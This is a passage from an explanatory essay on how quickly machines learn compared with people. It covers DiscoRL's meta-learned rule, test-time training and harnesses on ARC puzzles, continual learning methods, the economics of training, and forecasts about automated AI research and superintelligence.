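AdA's outer loop and Lake and Baroni's both produced a network that was ready for certain tasks. In DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project, the outer loop instead produced a rule for training other networks. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe how it works:

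1. Many agents each play a different game, and a separate network, the meta-network, decides how each agent's weights should change after what has just happened.
2. The outer loop measures how well the agents do after these changes.
3. It adjusts the meta-network so that the changes it makes in future will help the agents more.

At first the meta-network's weights are random, so the agents learn nothing useful. After many rounds, the meta-network becomes an effective method of reinforcement learning. The agents also make predictions whose meaning the researchers left undefined, and the meta-network learned how to use them. Some turned out to signal large rewards shortly before they arrived.

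The outer loop developed the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. The blog post *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that Disco57 averaged 13.86 on those same games, better than any earlier human-designed rule. That average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, and on the usual scale a score of 1 matches a standard human player.

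Oh and colleagues therefore used the rule to train new agents on games that had not been used to discover it, including ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game. The rule matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult tests, including games with completely different screens and controls. A second version, Disco103, whose outer loop used a more varied set of 103 environments, performed even better.

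DiscoRL improves the method of learning, but an agent that uses it still needs long practice on each game, and it learns NetHack slowly by human standards. DiscoRL nevertheless bears more directly on the evolutionary argument than AdA does. A good learning rule could fit in a genome, and DiscoRL shows that an automated search can find one that works well in environments beyond those used in the search.

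### Training on the puzzle itself

AdA's weights don't change during a test. In test-time training, a program changes the weights for each new task, using whatever examples come with it. Suppose an ARC puzzle has three example pairs, and in each pair a red shape drops to the bottom of the grid and turns blue. The program could proceed as follows:

1. Hide the second grid of one pair and train the network to produce it, with the other two pairs as examples. Then do the same for each of the other pairs.
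2. Make more practice puzzles by turning or mirroring all the grids, or by swapping colors throughout. If the grids turn by 90 degrees, the shapes fall sideways, but one rule still explains all three pairs.
3. Repeat until the network predicts the hidden grids well.
4. Give the network the puzzle's new grid and record its answer, then restore the old weights before the next puzzle.

The answer to the new grid stays hidden throughout. A grid has eight rotations and reflections, and there are 9! = 362,880 ways to rearrange nine colors, so each pair has nearly 3 million versions. These versions add no information about what the shapes do. The network learns from them which differences to ignore, and the programmer had to know that in advance.

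The purest example of this approach is CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights and starts each puzzle with no earlier training. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids, on the principle that a short description has probably captured the rule. It uses that description to fill in the missing grid. According to ARC Prize, it takes about 20 minutes per puzzle.

Other small networks train on many ARC puzzles together. The blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers to those puzzles. ARC Prize gives scores for CompressARC and for the Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer.

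| Network | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | One puzzle at a time | 20% to 34% | 4% |
| 67-cent transformer | Many puzzles together | 44% | 7% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Many puzzles together | 45% | 8% |

Training the 67-cent transformer on each puzzle separately lowered its ARC-AGI-1 score to 20%, the bottom of CompressARC's range. So more than half of its success depended on training on other puzzles, even though each puzzle has its own rule. The puzzles share ideas such as symmetry and filling in a shape, so a network that has learned these from other puzzles has less to learn from a new puzzle's three example pairs.

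Results on ARC-AGI-2 have since improved a great deal. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the 2026 ARC-AGI-2 contest's public leaderboard, which uses hidden puzzles despite its name. The winning score in the 2025 contest was 24.03%, which NVIDIA says its team achieved by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model. The newer model therefore beat that score within a year with about a fiftieth as many parameters. "From scratch" means it had no language pretraining, but doesn't rule out practice on large numbers of invented puzzles.

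*ARCANA* (2026) describes a system of similar size, with 48 million parameters, that scored 32.5% on ARC-AGI-2 under contest limits. Removing its test-time training cut accuracy by 7.5%, while removing another component cut it by 10.8%, so test-time training helped but wasn't the main reason the system worked.

The contest also leaves little time to train. According to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), one run has to cover 240 hidden puzzles in 12 hours on four graphics cards, or three minutes per puzzle. According to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), the Tiny Recursive Model normally needs about 750,000 training steps with 768 examples each, while the contest allows about 15,000 steps with 384 each, a hundredth as many examples in total. The researchers therefore trained the network on public puzzles beforehand and only adjusted it during the contest, so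 most of the learning happened before the test.

A program can also solve some of these puzzles without a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built one that searches for short programs that explain the example pairs, guided by some built-in knowledge of objects and patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in about 30 seconds each on an ordinary processor. Combined with NVIDIA's 2025 system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with 24.03% for NVIDIA's system alone, so the two evidently solve rather different puzzles.

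### Learning through notes and programs

The highest scores on both ARC contests in 2026 are far above those of the small networks, and at least one leading team achieved its score without changing any weights during the games. Frieder describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3's. For ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles, several copies of a language model write and test programs that turn input grids into output grids. Another step checks their solutions and revises the answers.

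In the games, the model tries a few moves at a time to test an idea about the rules. It writes the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and any useful code into files. The files remain when its input fills up and the record of earlier moves disappears. This addresses the memory problem that held back GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's original harness.

Much of the work went into fitting the model into memory. Its 176 billion parameters would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, but the four graphics cards in the ARC-AGI-2 contest hold 96 gigabytes in total. The team removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per weight, then retrained it to recover some of the lost accuracy. One submission in each contest also used weights already trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that the scores came from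 many choices that worked well together.

Other teams had similar experiences. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%. Its June entry was a much smaller language model that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize says the team found that its hand-built tools made the model play worse, and that better base models and being able to see pictures of the game helped more.

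The strongest demonstration with fixed weights comes from a harness called Schema, described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Schema has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's original harness. EMPA learned simple games by a similar method, but its programmers had decided in advance what its rules could contain, whereas Sol could write any program.

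That score is a little inflated. Whenever Sol scored below 80 on a game, it played again with more reasoning, and the better result counted. Anyone designing a harness also had access to the public games. Even so, the same weights did seven times better with a different way of recording and testing ideas, so Sol could learn far more from these games than its official score showed.

These results don't show that notes work better than changing weights, because Frieder's model was trained on a large part of the internet, while CompressARC had no training before it was given the puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats both approaches as versions of what it calls a refinement loop: a system proposes a solution, checks it and improves it. The solution can be a written program or a set of weights. Either way, the loop needs an automatic check, which ARC puzzles provide by including the answers to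 the examples, but most office work doesn't provide one.

### Learning that lasts

Frieder's model has the same weights after a game as before it. AdA's memory is cleared, and test-time training usually discards its changes. To get better at a job over months, a system has to keep what it learns, but storing this in the weights can damage older skills.

The one-weight network that illustrated MAML shows why. Its ideal weight was 0 for one task and 10 for the other. If it masters the first task and then trains only on the second, its weight moves from 0 to 10, and the first task's loss rises from 0 to 50. Replay, which mixes in old examples, would leave the weight at 9 and the first task's loss at 40.5. With a second weight, the network could store each answer separately. Large networks have plenty of weights, so the practical problem is to store new knowledge where it won't disturb the old.

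In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested a way to teach a language model new facts while limiting how much it forgets. Their model had a large table of memory slots and used only a few for each word. When it learned new facts, training changed only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts about equally well with this method as with two others, but its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change all the weights and 71% with a common method that trains a small add-on to the network.

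*Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), describes a model that learns how to study new material. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes and trains on them. An outer loop rewards notes that lead to better answers when the passage is no longer in the input. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly after training on its notes, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But when it studied one passage after another, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

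Both experiments deal mainly with facts, so retaining 89% of an old score doesn't show that a model could learn judgment, such as recognizing when a chart is cluttered, and apply it to new cases. If a model lost 11% of its remaining score with every batch of new facts, it would keep about 31% (0.89¹⁰) of the original after ten batches.

Researchers are building tests for longer periods of learning. NEVIS'22 put 100 tasks from 30 years of computer vision into a sequence, so that a system could reuse what it learned on earlier ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) aims to measure how systems acquire skills over a working lifetime. Another 2026 test, Continual Learning Bench, evaluates leading models in environments that keep changing as the model works. Such tests could show whether a model that has done 50 related tasks learns the next one faster than a fresh copy would.

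### New abilities or wider preparation?

CompressARC provides the clearest evidence that a system can learn something new from almost no data, because it has no training before it starts on a puzzle. Its programmers built in some assumptions about grids, and it learns everything else from the puzzle itself. This kind of learning is still weak, as CompressARC solves only 4% of ARC-AGI-2.

Lake and Baroni's network and AdA learn much faster, but mainly because they had practiced a wide range of problems. Their failures are better evidence of this than their successes, because both systems failed at kinds of problem they had hardly practiced.

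It is harder to judge how well the leading language models adapt, because outsiders don't know how much they were trained on similar games and puzzles. ARC Prize and the developer of the 67-cent transformer both suspect that synthetic data explains much of the models' progress on the still puzzles. The developer points out that models that did well on ARC-AGI-1 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 when it first came out, which wouldn't have happened if they had learned to reason about grids in general.

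DiscoRL is the best evidence that an outer loop can improve learning itself, but agents that use its rule don't learn in minutes the way AdA does. One system might be able to combine AdA's speed with DiscoRL's range, but AdA needed hundreds of years of simulated practice to learn quickly in just one kind of world.

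## Do machines need to learn as quickly as people?

Machines can take over a lot of common work without learning as quickly as people, because a developer pays for the training once and can then use the result billions of times. Quick learning matters much more for rare work and for knowledge that exists in only one workplace. AI companies hope that models trained to do AI research will close the gap in learning speed, but researchers disagree about whether closing it will take a new method of learning.

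### Sharing the cost of training

Patel imagines someone with a strange learning disability who must read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, who could still work on only one project at a time afterward. Models learn to program in much the same way, but *The data black hole at the center of AI* points out that what they learn can be used in billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can be profitable.

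The average cost of a job is

(training cost ÷ number of jobs) + cost of running the model for one job

Suppose a model costs $1 per job to run and a person charges $50. The table compares a model that costs $100 million to train with one that learns from a thousandth of the data and costs $100,000 to train. All these figures are invented for illustration.

| Jobs that use the skill | Cost per job, slow learner | Cost per job, quick learner |
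|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 1 million | $101 | $1.10 |
| 5,000, all in one workplace | $20,001 | $21 |

A machine that learns slowly becomes cheaper than a person after about two million jobs, and one that learns a thousand times more efficiently does so after about 2,000. For the most common skill, the more efficient learning saves ten cents per job. For a skill that only one workplace needs, it lowers the price per job from far above a person's to well below it.

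The LessWrong essay that tries to dissolve the sample efficiency gap takes this argument further. Its author thinks models could need 100 times as much data as people indefinitely and still automate jobs rapidly. People would keep an advantage only in work that costs more to automate than to pay a person to do, and that changes faster than developers can train models to do it.

### Preparing for work before it arrives

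Developers know what the common tasks are, so they can train models on them in advance. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how data companies divide the economy into ever narrower specialties, for example from finance to private equity, then to buyouts with borrowed money, then to such buyouts across borders. The company then hires someone who does this work to design a realistic exercise, with confidential documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI agents now speed up the process, for instance by interviewing the expert. If that makes exercises cheaper, covering rarer tasks will become profitable.

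Frequent retraining could also make up for slow learning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, discussed this in September with Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten, which runs a platform for training models, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). According to a Chinese-language report by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill gave the example of the company Cursor, which tests an updated version of its coding model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. The three expect developers to go from releasing a new model every three months to every week, every day and eventually every hour.

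A model that is updated every night can learn from all its copies. If 10,000 copies each receive one correction during the day, the developer can train the model on 10,000 corrections that night. This should work well for mistakes that the model makes everywhere, but not for a preference that only one customer has.

### Work that nobody can prepare for

Jobs differ in how much unfamiliar work they involve. Patel notes that machines replaced many bank tellers and travel agents long before modern AI, because the work was predictable. Other jobs bring problems every day that are quite unlike anything in the training data, and Patel thinks software engineering is one of them. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. But higher demand wouldn't show that models learn too slowly, because cheaper software could increase demand for engineers however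 well models learn.

Local knowledge is a stronger reason to want quick learning. Dwarkesh Patel spent over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for podcast production, according to an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When Patel wrote an essay with a model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad. It began to make good suggestions after Patel rewrote some of them, but it lost this sense of Patel's style when the session ended. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies that this is now a "Skill Issue", and that Patel had put in very little of the work that could go into such tools. That seems plausible for a writer's style, since a user can supply old drafts at the start of each session. It is less convincing for judgment that experts use but cannot describe, which models often fail to pick up from examples.

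Developers could instead update a separate copy of the model for each customer. O'Neill warned that after hundreds of small updates, models trained on a customer's examples start to lose general abilities they learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so the model keeps more of its abilities but can absorb little new knowledge.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed make a more general case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs continual updating. They consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that keep learning, so they have a stake in the answer. Their argument shows only that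 machines must keep learning after training ends, which a machine could do for years while still needing thousands of examples of each new thing.

### Can slow learners invent a quick one?

Patel says AI companies plan to handle jobs full of unfamiliar problems by automating AI research first. The automated researchers would then work out how machines can learn from less data.

The plan doesn't require the models that do AI research to learn quickly themselves. AI research is one occupation, and a valuable one, so companies can afford to spend an enormous amount on training models to do it. Researchers also need to find a better learning method only once, because every later model can use it. Natural selection and DiscoRL's outer loop are both precedents for a slow process producing a quicker learner.

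In June Patel left open whether slow learners could solve the remaining research problems. By November Patel thought they probably could, mainly because of models' progress in mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) describes models going from unreliable addition of four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. They did this by persisting and connecting ideas from many fields.

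The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that models solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training cheaper or the model smarter, which it can test by running the recipe.

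Patel's example is the transformer, introduced in 2017. Other researchers had already identified attention, its core mechanism, as a good way to pass information across long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless search through combinations of known ideas might have found it.

### What would the automated researchers measure?

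A search of this kind needs a score to improve. Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that defining a good score is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several:

- how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on
- how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen
- how many open mathematical problems it solves
- how quickly a model that knows only what people had written by 1700 could work out general relativity

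Results from games support Wu. Patel says how quickly people master new games is one of the main ways they differ from current AI. But GPT-6 Astra already beats the median person at unfamiliar games, and it still fell well short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. An automated researcher that had worked only on improving the game score would have stopped too early. A better target would be the number of examples and corrections a model needs to learn unfamiliar office work, but experts would have to judge the results, which would make each experiment slow.

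Patel also argues that improvements in learning tend to spread to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems.

Much of the recent progress came from better data rather than better learning, though. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic text. Patel thinks this is good news for automation, because machine-learning researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else. But automating this work could produce models that are trained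 on better data but are no better at learning from small amounts of it.

Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which will make experiments much easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature". O'Neill likewise distinguishes research with a measurable goal from open-ended research, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. DeepMind had hoped to reach intelligence through games, while OpenAI's Alec Radford chose to train a network to predict huge amounts of text. O'Neill doubts that optimizing DeepMind's approach would have led to Radford's, and worries that today's AI may be unable to invent whatever comes next. The models' poor results on Epoch AI's InnovationEval give this worry some support.

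### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and perhaps as early as 2027.

Besides mathematics, Patel cites signs that AI is already speeding up AI research:

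- METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI.
- Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
- The heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer.

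OpenAI's figure measures how much researchers use AI, not how much it helps them. METR's finding is more direct, but invertedpassion points out that METR had to leave out data Anthropic wouldn't let it share, and that a company about to go public benefits from appearing to accelerate. Patel thinks automated research could fit the progress from GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-6 into one year. That is about six years of progress, or a sixfold speed-up, compared with the twofold speed-up METR measured.

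Several other people shortened their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks they moved in the right direction but worries that some now expect full superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate recorded for the same podcast in late November, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%.

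Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how much progress better software can produce by itself. Even if a company's chips and real-world data stayed fixed, better AI would use them more efficiently to build still better AI, but this may not continue long enough to produce, say, ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of such a speedup in the next three years at 10% to 20%. Kokotajlo expects the "data inefficiency" of current models to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated.

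Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online game store, and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Steam's games are far more varied than those in ARC-AGI-3, so Erdil doesn't expect unfamiliar games to remain difficult for AI for long, even though Erdil expects full automation to take 14 years.

### Is a better learning method missing?

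Steven Byrnes thinks current AI lacks a learning method that the brain has. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects superintelligence to come from a very different, "brain-like" kind of AI, not from larger language models. He argues that if any known method could learn to drive the way a teenager does, someone would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

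Byrnes also thinks this method would run on modest hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming graphics card could run an AI as capable as a brilliant person, after a few years of work on its efficiency. By 2025, Byrnes's best guess was that one such card could also train such an AI from scratch. This estimate is based more on how much computation Byrnes thinks the brain does than on how little data people need.

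Cotra assumed that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, while a gaming card manages very roughly 10^14. At that rate, the card would need 180 years to repeat the computation of an 18-year childhood. Byrnes's guess therefore requires the brain to do less useful computation than Cotra assumed. But a thousand cards could do the same work in about two months if it divided neatly among them, so even if Byrnes is wrong about the single card, he could still be right that a company wouldn't need a giant data center.

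The LessWrong essay argues that the ingredients of efficient learning are mostly known. On this view, people look efficient because they start with strong priors, have very large brains, and plan with an internal model of the world. The brain's way of adjusting its connections probably has no advantage on computer chips, since it evolved to cope with slow and noisy cells. Methods that help machines learn from less data also tend to use more computation. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on pairs of related documents so it could write new ones, then added these to another model's training text. This recovered up to about 60% of the gain from having 20 times as much original text. The essay's author expects training a human-level AI to take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best gaming card could supply.

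The argument about computation seems stronger than the explanation of why machines learn more slowly than people, because brain size, inherited knowledge and sensory data don't seem to account for most of the difference. Planning with a learned model saves a lot of data, as EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 show, but so far only in limited worlds such as video games. There may therefore be a better way of learning, though it might still need a lot of computation.

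Yarrow Bouchard, another writer on AI, thinks the same gap suggests that general AI is distant. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved research problems, along with planning at several levels of detail, continual learning, learning from video, generalization and reliability. Bouchard thinks language models have made no progress on any of them, and that general AI is very unlikely within five to ten years. The claim of no progress is hard to maintain now that models can work out unfamiliar games and complete day-long software tasks. Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that something fundamental is missing, but we can't infer from this how long it will take to find.

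### What would favor each view?

| View | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Byrnes: a much more efficient method exists | A new method cuts both data and computation by a factor of hundreds or more, across many kinds of task |
| LessWrong essay: known ingredients, more computation | Larger networks, learned world models and replay steadily reduce the data needed for new skills, while computation per example rises |
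| Bouchard: general AI is distant | Years of much larger models and automated research leave the data needed for each new skill almost unchanged |

Driving would make a good test. In a discussion with Byrnes, the essay's author gave a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from roughly two years of varied driving. That version would need over 1,000 times as much memory as Tesla's current in-car computer has, so the test would have to run on a bigger machine. If the model succeeded, it would show that known methods can get close to human efficiency when size isn't a constraint. Failure would support Byrnes's and Bouchard's views about equally, because both expect known methods to fall short.

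Telling those two apart would require watching how quickly a replacement appears. A few years of slow progress would be only weak evidence for Bouchard, because a good idea can spread quickly. For example, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became a central part of training for every leading model within about a year.
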